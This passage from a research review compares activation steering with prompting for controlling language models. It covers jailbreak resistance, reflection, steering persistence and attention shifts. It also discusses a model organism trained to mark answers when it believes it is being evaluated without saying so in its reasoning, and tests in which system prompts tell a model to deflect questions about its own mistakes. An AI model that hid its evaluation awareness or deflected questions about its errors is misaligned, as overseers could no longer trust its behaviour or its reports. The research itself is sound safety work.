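Results for a fifth type, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

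Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's general disposition but can't supply the particular facts that an identity requires. The model must already contain the facts about Marie Curie, since the prompt brings them out, but adding one average direction apparently doesn't bring them out. Bas and Novak edited only one layer, however, and a different layer might have worked better for roles and public figures.

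Even the narrow wins for steering are doubtful, because a high score for extraversion means little if the answer is incoherent or off-topic. Steered text averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text, and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with around 80. These averages cover all trials, so the best steering strengths may have harmed the text less.

Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that controlling for coherence would have reversed the finding for at least some of these behaviours. They built simple vectors the same way, also on Llama 3.1 8B, and two of their three traits, sycophancy and hallucination, were among Bas and Novak's misaligned behaviours. When the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, the simple vector scored 30.2 and the prompt 95.7. When they let the steered text's coherence fall to 80, the vector's score rose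 to 49.8. Comparing only the strength of a trait can therefore make steering look as good as prompting when it isn't.

### Resisting attacks

Steering had a clearer advantage on safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested models on SafeEdit, which includes 48 kinds of jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's safety training), and on a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They compared steering with a handwritten safety prompt and one that a language model had generated. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B gave these average rates of safe responses:

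| Method | Safe responses | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| Generated prompt | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 95.1% | 75.2% |
| Vector filtered with a sparse autoencoder | 97.6% | 71.7% |

The paper's own method, in the last row, was the safest, but the simple vector achieved most of the gain with almost no loss in mathematics performance. Steering had a larger advantage in Gemma-2-9B before instruction training, where the best prompt reached 63.2% and the simple vector 79.9%. That comparison is less meaningful, because such a model often fails to follow any instruction.

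Wang and colleagues checked whether the prompts were just badly chosen by placing them at several positions and turning each one into a steering vector. Each vector was the difference between the model's hidden states at one token with and without the prompt. The vectors worked much better than the prompts they came from, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. This is probably because a jailbreak is text written to outweigh other text, and a steering vector isn't part of the text, so an attacker who can only write messages can't tell the model to ignore it.

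They also compared how far each method could move the model's behaviour in either direction. With up to 16 examples of safe or unsafe answers in the prompt, the rate of safe responses on SafeEdit ranged from 58.8% to 83.4%. With steering strengths from −10 to 10, it ranged from 16.6% to 100%. But steering's useful range was narrower than that, because the model reached 100% at the extremes partly by producing repetitive text that was harmless only because it had no meaningful content.

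### Making a model reconsider

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on reflection, a behaviour that matters in reasoning traces. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B school mathematics problems with a worked solution that contained a deliberate mistake, then added one word and let the model continue. These are not reasoning models, and they had not written the mistaken solutions themselves. Because the added word came after the reasoning, the test is closer to inserting text mid-reasoning than to using an ordinary prompt.

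The word made a large difference to how often the model reached the correct answer:

| Text added | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| Neutral symbols (average) | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

Chang and colleagues built steering vectors from the differences between these conditions and added them once, at one layer and at the position of the added word. Steering toward reflection raised accuracy, but consistently less than writing an explicit word like "Wait" did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect. This difference may help explain why steering has been more successful at shortening reasoning than at improving it. But they didn't tune the vector's strength, so a stronger or longer edit might have narrowed the gap with explicit words.

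The vectors were more useful for finding new words to insert. The researchers searched each model's vocabulary for words that shifted the hidden state in the same direction as the known reflective words. In Gemma3-4B, they found "Oops", which gave 70.3% accuracy, higher than any of the words they started with. Someone with access to a model's hidden states can therefore use them to choose better text, then control the model with that text alone.

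One result on reasoning favours steering. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model can judge an argument by its logic rather than by how believable its content is. It reports that step-by-step reasoning scored 12% to 64% lower than steering across all settings tested with Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. But asking a model to reason in steps is different from telling it to ignore the content, so this is weak evidence of how steering compares with a prompt written for that purpose.

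### A reasoning model that reacts to being tested

The most relevant comparison for current reasoning models comes from a study of whether models can tell when they are being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model reasons before it answers, but the training made its outputs considerably shorter.

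The researchers tried two ways to change the model's belief about whether it was being evaluated. The first was to add a sentence to the system prompt saying that the interaction was an evaluation, was not an evaluation, or was a deployment (real use). The second was to steer the model toward evaluation or deployment by adding a vector, built from contrasting descriptions of the two situations, at six layers. They chose the layers and steering strengths using separate data, but used fixed prompts without a comparable search.

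The table shows how often the section sign appeared, in per cent, on four of the 14 test sets. HarmBench contains harmful requests, WildChat contains real conversations, and BBH and MMLU are ability tests:

| Control | HarmBench | WildChat | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 14.8 | 63.2 | 99.7 |
| Prompt: evaluation | 94.3 | 62.1 | 83.3 | 99.9 |
| Vector toward evaluation | 40.8 | 37.5 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
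| Prompt: deployment | 3.3 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 98.3 |
| Vector toward deployment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 90.6 |
| Prompt: not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The prompt beat the vector at steering toward evaluation on 12 of the 14 test sets, often by a wide margin, and the two methods were nearly tied on the other two. When steering away from evaluation, the result depended on the prompt's wording. The vector was more effective than the "deployment" prompt on all 14 sets, but the "not an evaluation" prompt was at least as effective as the vector on 13 sets and only 0.1 points behind on the other. On MMLU, the vector lowered the rate by 9 points and the better prompt lowered it by almost 100.

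Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the word "deployment" in a prompt doesn't rule out what the model believes about a test-like question. If they had tried only that wording, they would have concluded that steering suppressed the sign better than prompting. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison that uses a single prompt.

The experiment may also favour prompts. The researchers trained the behaviour into the model using many documents that described it in words, but built the vector from the model as it was before this training. A vector from the trained model might have worked better. Both the prompts and the vector affected a sign that appears only after the reasoning trace, but the model's outputs were shortened, so this is a weak test of whether either effect would last through a long trace.

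### Reasoning length and the largest models

Studies that steer the length of reasoning often don't compare steering with a prompt that asks for the same change. Wang and colleagues made a vector from a long and a short version of the reasoning for one example, and used it to lengthen or shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on school mathematics. They describe the control as flexible and accurate, but they compared different strengths of the vector only with each other, not with a prompt.

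A prompt might have performed well against steering. Xia and colleagues' prompt for short reasoning steps cut this model's tokens by more than half on MATH-500, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Because the two methods were tested in separate experiments, we can't tell whether steering would have saved as many tokens with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Vitenko compared a vector with three published ways of shortening reasoning: SEAL; NoWait, which suppresses words associated with hesitation; and DEER, which stops the reasoning once a trial answer looks confident. On the full set of GSM8K school problems, the vector cut Qwen3-1.7B's token output by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.82 points. At half strength, the vector's balance of savings and accuracy was between those of SEAL and DEER. None of the three methods instructs the model to reason briefly, so the comparison doesn't show whether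 a prompt could save as many tokens.

No published study seems to compare steering with a well-optimised prompt on the largest reasoning models of 2026. The closest experiment used Qwen3.5-27B and measured only one sign in the final answer. This gap matters most for rules about the reasoning trace, where prompts often fail on open models and steering has the most room to do better than prompts.

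## Do prompts and activation edits act on the model in the same way?

Prompts and activation edits act on the model in partly similar ways, but nobody has shown that they are equivalent. Their effects can add up predictably, and editing one token can replace an added prompt token in one small part of the model's computation. But a prompt also rearranges hidden states in ways that adding a single vector can't reproduce.

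### Evidence and starting odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) describes both prompts and activation edits as changing a model's "belief" in a hidden concept, such as a persona. In practice, this belief is the probability the model gives to answers that fit the concept.

Their account uses Bayes' rule. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand, called the prior, multiplied by a factor for the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Examples in the prompt supply the evidence, and a steering vector shifts the prior:

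ln(odds) = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. The α in the exponent is unrelated to steering strength.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds depend on how far the hidden state lies along one direction, moving it along that direction adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The exponent reflects earlier findings that language models gain less from each additional example in prompts with many examples, whereas an ideal learner would give every example equal weight.

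With made-up values of b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities of an answer that fits the persona:

| Examples in the prompt | Steering away (m = −1) | No steering | Steering toward (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Moving from the left column to the right always adds 4 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 55. With no examples, the behaviour stays rare. With 16 examples, the same change takes the model from mostly refusing the persona to mostly adopting it. The formula therefore predicts sudden changes in behaviour near even odds, at

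N* = (−(b + a·m) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N* is 16 without steering and about 7 with m = 1. The table also suggests why combining the methods can help so much. Four examples alone give 4.7% and steering alone gives 1.8%, but both together give 27%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompt contained up to 128 example questions, each with the answer the persona would give. They steered one layer with a difference-of-means vector. For each persona and model, they fitted the formula's four numbers to averages for 725 combinations of steering strength and number of examples.

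They then predicted the results for strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. For the crossover point N*, the correlations between predicted and actual values were 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models.

That is a close fit for a formula with four adjustable numbers. But most of the omitted steering strengths lay between ones used in the fitting, so this mainly tested interpolation. The formula also failed at high strengths, where answers drifted toward 50–50 even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

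The results support adding the terms together better than they support the names given to them. Because the terms add, the probabilities would be the same if the vector counted as extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues call the vector's effect a change to the prior because it shifts the log odds equally for every input.

The prompts in these tests were lists of examples, so the formula doesn't show how many examples an instruction such as "Answer as a psychopath would" is equivalent to. Each test also ended with a single yes-or-no answer, so the tests provide no evidence about behaviour over a long reasoning trace.

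### Replacing a prompt token with an edit

Zhu and Zhu compared prompting and activation editing at a single attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. If a prompt ends with token t, a user can either append another token, p, or add a vector r to the hidden state of t. Their theorem gives a condition under which adding some r gives the head exactly the same output as appending p would.

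For example, suppose the head gives t a weight of 3 and p a weight of 1, before it scales all the weights to sum to one. If their contents are the numbers 2 and 6, together they contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted content of 3×2 + 1×6 = 12. An edited t with weight 4 and content 3 would contribute the same amounts on its own, so the head's output would stay the same if nothing else changed.

In symbols, a is a token's weight before scaling and v is its content. The edited token needs

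a′ = aₜ + aₚ

v′ = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

The head computes a token's key and content by multiplying its hidden state h by two fixed matrices, so k = W_K h and v = W_V h. The required edit is

r = [aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)] (hₚ − hₜ) + cz

The first part moves the hidden state of t some of the way toward that of p, a quarter of the way in the example. This produces the right content but usually the wrong weight. The second part corrects the weight by adding a direction z, in an amount c, that affects the weight but not the content. The theorem can then be stated briefly:

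If W_V z = 0 and q·(W_K z) ≠ 0 for some z, there is an r such that o_steer = o_prompt.

Here q is the query of the token doing the reading, and o is the head's output.

This result depends on what Zhu and Zhu call fixed-state assumptions. These assumptions hold the query and all other hidden states constant, and they leave out how the model rescales hidden states and encodes word order. But in a working model, an edit at one layer also changes the input to every later layer.

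### Why longer prompts are harder to match

The edit r is built for one query, but every later token has its own. The match stays exact for queries that differ from the original only in certain directions. Outside that set,

‖o_steer − o_prompt‖ ≤ Cρ

where ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest one with an exact match. The constant C depends on the keys, the contents and the edit. The error can therefore grow no faster than in proportion to the distance, and it also has an upper limit set by how much the tokens' contents differ.

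Each added prompt token can introduce another direction in which the query must not change if an activation edit is to match the prompt exactly. If keys have 128 numbers, an edit that replaces one added token restricts at most two directions and leaves at least 126 free. An edit that replaces 50 tokens can restrict 51. At 127 tokens, there may be no free directions left, so the edit might match the prompt exactly only for the original query.

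Editing more tokens with the same vector doesn't solve this problem, because each edited token can add another restriction. Zhu and Zhu measured the errors in OLMo 3 7B on 100 examples, using the model's full attention computation. Errors rose with distance from the matching set, and generally with the number of added or edited tokens.

A layer's heads all read the same edited hidden state, so a single r would have to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu constructed a case with two heads in which each head has an edit that works for it, but no single edit works for both. The layer's output can sometimes still match if the heads' errors cancel when the model combines their outputs. But matching one head at one layer is a much weaker result than making two whole models behave alike.

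The theorem also applies to an edit built for a particular prompt and query, whereas researchers normally reuse one vector for many inputs. In OLMo 3 7B, a difference-of-means vector for safety pointed partly in the same direction as edits built to match a safety prompt. The paper's main text describes the two as "highly correlated", but its appendix claims only partial alignment and notes that the vector is not guaranteed to satisfy the matching conditions.

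### Steering for one token or five

A prompt influences the whole response, even though it doesn't change after the model starts writing. If an activation edit can work in a similar way, it may not need to be applied at every token. Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which steers the model briefly, starting at the last prompt token.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving it in plain text. One type of edit added a vector to the hidden state, and the other rotated the hidden state to a chosen angle without changing its length.

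For each method, they looked for the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal ability. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro exam questions for the first three tasks and with accuracy on MATH-500 for the formatting tasks.

Steering one or five tokens often gave a better trade-off between control and ability than steering every token. On harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens made the model only slightly safer and reduced its ability more. In some settings, control was stronger with steering on every token, or with several schedules that faded the strength out or adjusted it as the model wrote. None of these schedules consistently improved both control and ability.

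A stronger edit can partly replace a longer one. To reproduce the effect of editing several tokens at strength λ by editing only token j, the approximate strength is

β = λ (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum covers all the tokens in the longer edit. If five tokens have equal attention weights, one token needs five times the strength. This rule matches one head's output, which is not the same as the best behaviour, so the researchers still chose strengths by testing.

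Prompts worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so the plain-text instruction had to override that tendency. This fits the earlier evidence that prompts are less effective against trained defaults. But each prompt was a single fixed instruction, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", while the layers and strengths for steering were chosen by search. A similar search over prompts might have changed some of these results.

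The formatting tasks are the most relevant to reasoning. The model solved each problem step by step, in up to 4,096 tokens, and had to end with a line beginning "The answer is". An edit to one or five tokens at the start could still affect the format of that last line.

This is good evidence that steering doesn't always have to continue at every token. But a format for the last line is a single choice, while a ban on commas applies throughout the response. The solutions were also much shorter than the longest reasoning traces.

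How the effect lasts is still unclear. In one example, a single edit led the model to begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal could have followed from that word. The earlier text less obviously explains an answer format that appears only at the end. Later tokens may instead draw on the edited hidden state through attention. Restoring that hidden state to its unedited value partway through, while keeping the text, would help separate these explanations, but Zhu and Zhu did not test this.

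### Vectors trained for prompt tokens

Zhu and Zhu took existing kinds of vector and applied them briefly. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, instead trained vectors to act only on a few prompt tokens. Their preferred version applies the vectors to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not to the text the model generates. Training sets each vector's direction and strength together, so developers don't have to search for the right strength each time they add a concept.

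The table below compares this method with prompts and with trained vectors applied to every token. The first three rows give AxBench scores out of 2, and the last three give accuracy on a short version of GSM8K with the model under the same kind of control.

| Test and model | No control | Prompt | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
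| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | – | 1.075 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| AxBench, Qwen2.5-32B | – | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |

The four-token vector scored higher than the full one in every row, with a very large difference in mathematics. It still lowered mathematics scores more than a prompt did. On AxBench, it scored higher than the prompt in two models, but the Qwen result covers only 100 concepts, compared with 500 for each Gemma model. On Gemma-2-9B, it also scored below Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific edit.

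In a smaller test with ten concepts per model, Bao and colleagues found that editing every prompt token brought out the concept more strongly than editing fewer, but lowered the overall score because answers became less relevant or less fluent.

Editing four tokens can also have less effect in a longer prompt, possibly because attention is spread over more tokens. The researchers used mathematics prompts averaging about 1,000 tokens and scored how well the answers combined the concept with the task. Ordinary prompting did best in all three models. The four-token vector did worse than the full vector in both Gemma models (0.58 against 0.75 in the 9-billion-parameter model) but better in Qwen2.5-32B (1.08 against 0.90).

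Bao and colleagues report that steering vectors applied at every token work by a different mechanism from those applied only to the prompt, and that the best directions differ too, so developers can't simply take an existing every-token vector and confine it to the prompt. This seems to conflict with Prefix Steering, in which Zhu and Zhu did much the same thing with difference-of-means vectors. However, they readjusted the strength, and most of their tasks involved broad behaviours such as politeness rather than the specific concepts in AxBench. An existing vector may therefore work when applied briefly, even if another vector would work better. Neither paper tests both kinds of vector on the same task.

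### When one direction is not enough

The studies described so far test whether an edit can have the same effect as a prompt. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) instead examined what kind of edit a prompt makes to a model's activations. They used three language models and three models that also accept images, with up to about 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same texts or images with two different questions, such as "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?"

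At each layer, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the input and fitted formulas to turn the states from the first question into those from the second. They started with the simplest kind of change and allowed more freedom at each stage:

1. **Translation** adds the same vector to every hidden state, as ordinary steering does.
2. **Rotation with uniform scaling** also turns the whole set of states and makes it larger or smaller.
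3. **Rotation with separate scaling** can stretch each axis by a different amount.
4. **An affine map** can also mix the axes, and has the form h′ = Mh + b, where M is a matrix.
5. **A nonlinear map** uses a small neural network to allow curved changes.

Translation explained the largest share of the change on held-out texts or images. The affine stage generally added the next largest share, and the nonlinear network added little. By this measure, much of a prompt's effect resembles steering with a single vector.

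Translation can't bring together images with the same number of people or separate images with different numbers, because adding b to two hidden states leaves the difference between them unchanged. An affine map multiplies the difference x by a matrix M, which can enlarge the parts that reflect the count and shrink the rest. The affine map was the first stage that nearly reproduced the grouping produced by the second question.

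The researchers then put the transformed hidden states back into the models, at one layer and one token. In one test, LLaVA-OneVision was given an image and asked for the capital of France, and the edits were meant to make it count people instead. Translation switched it to counting, but it answered "two" for almost every image, so the count hardly depended on the image. The affine edit produced answers that varied with the image, such as zero, two, four and five, though some were wrong.

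Translation did much better when the original question was whether the image contained people, turning "yes" into counts of one, two, four or five. That question had presumably already brought information about people into the hidden state, so one vector could change how the model reported it. After a question about France, the edit also had to bring out information that differed from image to image.

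This may help explain why Bas and Novak's vectors did worse on roles and named people than on personality traits, since a role calls for different facts from question to question. Varying the steering strength by token helps control when to steer, but it still moves every hidden state along the same line.

Richer edits have many more parameters to fit. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,096 entries and an affine map's matrix has about 16.8 million. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map to one pair of questions, using at most 1,920 texts or images. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted to rewordings of a question worked almost as well on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. The maps transferred only partially to different data.

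The experiments used short questions, not long system prompts or reasoning traces. Even a question as simple as how many people are in a picture sometimes needed more than one added vector, so an instruction with several rules and exceptions probably will too.

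## Do activation edits last, and what do they damage?

Activation edits can hold for 10 or 20 turns of conversation, but the simplest ones often damage the text. A vector added at every token doesn't fade the way a distant instruction can, but its effect can still weaken in a long context, reverse on particular prompts, or be counteracted by the model. Strong edits also make models worse at mathematics, at finding information and sometimes at refusing harmful requests. Most of these results come from chat models and fairly short answers, so they are weak evidence about reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

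### Steering against a hostile system prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could restore good behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B when the system prompt called for the opposite. In the honesty test, the prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and should deflect questions about it. In the compassion test, the prompt made the model dismissive toward people in distress.

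For each trait, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the hidden states of good and bad responses. This gave them a direction u of length 1 and a boundary m between the two groups. If ρ = u·h is the amount of the direction in a token's hidden state h, the three edits they compared are:

Fixed: h′ = h + αv

Target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u, if ρ < m

Mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u, if ρ < m

The fixed edit is ordinary steering, with v pointing along u. The target and mirror edits leave a token alone if it is already on the good side of the boundary. Otherwise, the target edit moves it to a set value s, while the mirror edit moves it by more the farther it is from the boundary. With m = 1, s = 5 and α = 1, the target edit moves tokens at −1 and 0.8 to 5, while the mirror edit moves them to 3 and 1.2. Both leave a token at 2 unchanged.

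A grader model scored each trait from 0 to 100. Without steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion under a good system prompt, but only 24 and 25 under the hostile ones. Steering under the hostile prompts gave these scores:

| Edit | Honesty, all tokens | Honesty, response only | Compassion, all tokens | Compassion, response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
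| Target | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |

Steering all tokens, including those of the prompt, recovered most of the lost honesty. Steering only the response recovered much less, and Qwen showed the same pattern. Herbster and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt's hidden states weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to write. If the edit covers only the response, the model can still attend to the intact instruction as it generates each token. Steering every generated token is therefore not always enough to overcome a prompt.

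For the multi-turn tests, the researchers steered all tokens and had an unsteered copy of the model play the user. The honesty test had 20 conversations of five turns, in which the user asked about a different part of the failure each time. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns. With each of the three edits, both traits stayed restored throughout the conversations.

In the honesty conversations, coherence stayed close to the honest baseline. In Llama's compassion conversations, it declined under the fixed edit but held up under the other two. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply also rose under the fixed edit, from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine, but stayed stable under the mirror edit.

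Some of this persistence may come from the model's earlier replies. By turn five, the context contains four honest ones, and models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Switching off the vector halfway through the conversation would separate this effect from the vector's.

The honesty edits also harmed unrelated abilities. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The fixed edit lowered this score by about 13 points, the target edit by about 16 and the mirror edit by about 3. The target edit caused the largest drop because many ordinary tokens fell on the wrong side of Llama's honesty boundary, so it altered text that had nothing to do with honesty. In Qwen, the target edit lowered the score by less than one point.

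Another test, using a prompt that demanded insults, suggests that a coherence score can miss serious damage. At strength 3, the fixed edit raised Llama's score for non-toxic replies from 19.6 to 85.0, with coherence at 90.5. On ordinary requests at the same strength, the steered answers won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model's. The two measurements used nearby layers (26 and 29), so they don't describe exactly the same edit.

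### A cleaner vector over 20 turns

A vector can do damage because it contains more than the intended behaviour. If most of the examples used to build a "polite" vector are about cooking, the vector will also push the model toward cooking, at every token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out such extras by comparing the target concept with several others:

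A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)

The matrix S measures how far a concept's examples lie from the overall average in each direction, and r sets the penalty for directions that the other concepts share. A has its largest values in directions where the target concept varies and the others don't. The method keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along these directions.

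To test the filter, the researchers built vectors for ten AxBench concepts, using examples that were about 90% from one topic. This lowered the unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction, so it mostly represented the topic. The filtered vector scored 0.543, with a similarity of 0.07.

In 20-turn conversations, the filtered vector held a joint concept and fluency score of 80% and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. This is good evidence that a steering vector can last, but the system prompt lasted about as well, so the result gives no reason to prefer steering for long conversations.

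### Long contexts and the pull on attention

Some forms of steering fade as the context grows. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to put its whole response in quotation marks while it looked for facts hidden in a long text. They tested query steering, which adds a vector to the queries that attention uses, and a related method that edits the input to attention. The third row shows their correction to query steering.

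| Method | Compliance at 1K tokens | At 4K | At 16K | Facts found at 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% | 72.6% |
| Steering the attention input | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 55.7% |
| Corrected query steering | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% | 88.2% |

The unsteered model found 97.8% of the facts at 16K. The experiment covers only one model and one formatting rule. It did not test a written instruction, so it does not show whether a prompt would have faded more or less than these vectors did.

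Query steering acts entirely through attention. If the vector r has strength λ, the attention score of token j changes by

λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key's length. If every score changed by the same amount, the attention weights would stay the same. But r matches some keys better than others, so weight moves between tokens.

Suppose an attention head gives the price in a word problem a score of 3 and each of five filler words a score of 0. The price gets exp(3) / (exp(3) + 5), or 80%, of the attention. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 and raises each filler word's score by 1, the price's share falls to 35%.

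Luo and colleagues found that such shifts in attention were common. In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one example, a model steered toward power-seeking said that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the problem did.

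Preventing every shift in attention also removed most of the steering effect. The correction, called Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, is more selective. It takes the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens, finds the main directions U among those differences, and removes them from the vector:

r′ = r − UUᵀr

The corrected vector can still move attention among the important tokens. The correction applies only to the 20% of attention heads most prone to harmful shifts.

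Averaged over four steering tasks, plain query steering lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics from 75.2% to 22.5%. With the correction, accuracy was 66.6%, and the steering effect was nearly as strong. But the researchers chose each steering strength to maximise the target behaviour, without regard to the model's ability, so a milder vector would probably have done less damage even without the correction.

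Adding an ordinary vector to hidden states did even worse on GSM8K, at 14.0%. The correction doesn't directly apply to this method, because changing a hidden state also changes keys, contents and the rest of the layer's computation.

### When a model resists the vector

A model can sometimes return to its task while a vector is still steering it off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 38 "explain how" questions and, at every generated token, boosted a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

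In one response, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The grader scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first, so about half of the restarts helped. The four smaller models each restarted successfully in less than 1% of responses. These figures exclude recoveries without an explicit restart.

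Several controls help explain what happened:

- **No steering.** There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses, so the models don't normally do this on such questions.
- **Off-topic text without the vector.** The researchers gave an unsteered Llama the opening of a steered response. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model therefore doesn't need to detect the vector, because reading its own off-topic text is enough.
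- **On-topic text with the vector.** If a restart works only because it puts relevant text in the context, any relevant passage of the same length should work as well. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no such passage and 30.4 with one. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relevant context explains about half of the improvement after a restart. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model. Part of it could also be a selection effect, because the study defines these episodes as restarts that improved the answer but did not select the other continuations for success.

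The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired questions with either the right response or a response to another question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the successful restart rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower the successful restart rate, which was 4.2%. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features cut successful restarts by 30% to 45%.

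These features evidently contribute to restarting, but most restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active on off-topic text and the rest were less active, so the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

None of the five models was a reasoning model. Reasoning models might undo steering more often, because they often learn to backtrack and a long trace gives them many chances to do so. This inference has some indirect support, since telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

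Other evidence suggests that training a model to correct itself wouldn't be enough. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, which made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. The kind of vector probably matters too. A vector that puts body positions into an answer about probability creates an obvious mistake to correct, but one for politeness or shorter reasoning doesn't. Vitenko's vector, for example, kept suppressing paragraphs of doubt up to the fiftieth paragraph of a trace.

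### Prompts on which a vector fails

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Braun studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two measurements of the training examples predicted which behaviours a difference-of-means vector could steer reliably.

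One is directional agreement, which is how closely the differences between paired training examples point the same way. Each pair has one example with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average difference between their hidden states. In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average (2, 0), and both point roughly the same way as the average. The differences (5, 4) and (−1, −4) also average (2, 0), but (−1, −4) points partly the opposite way. The second set therefore gives much less reason to expect the vector to work on a new prompt.

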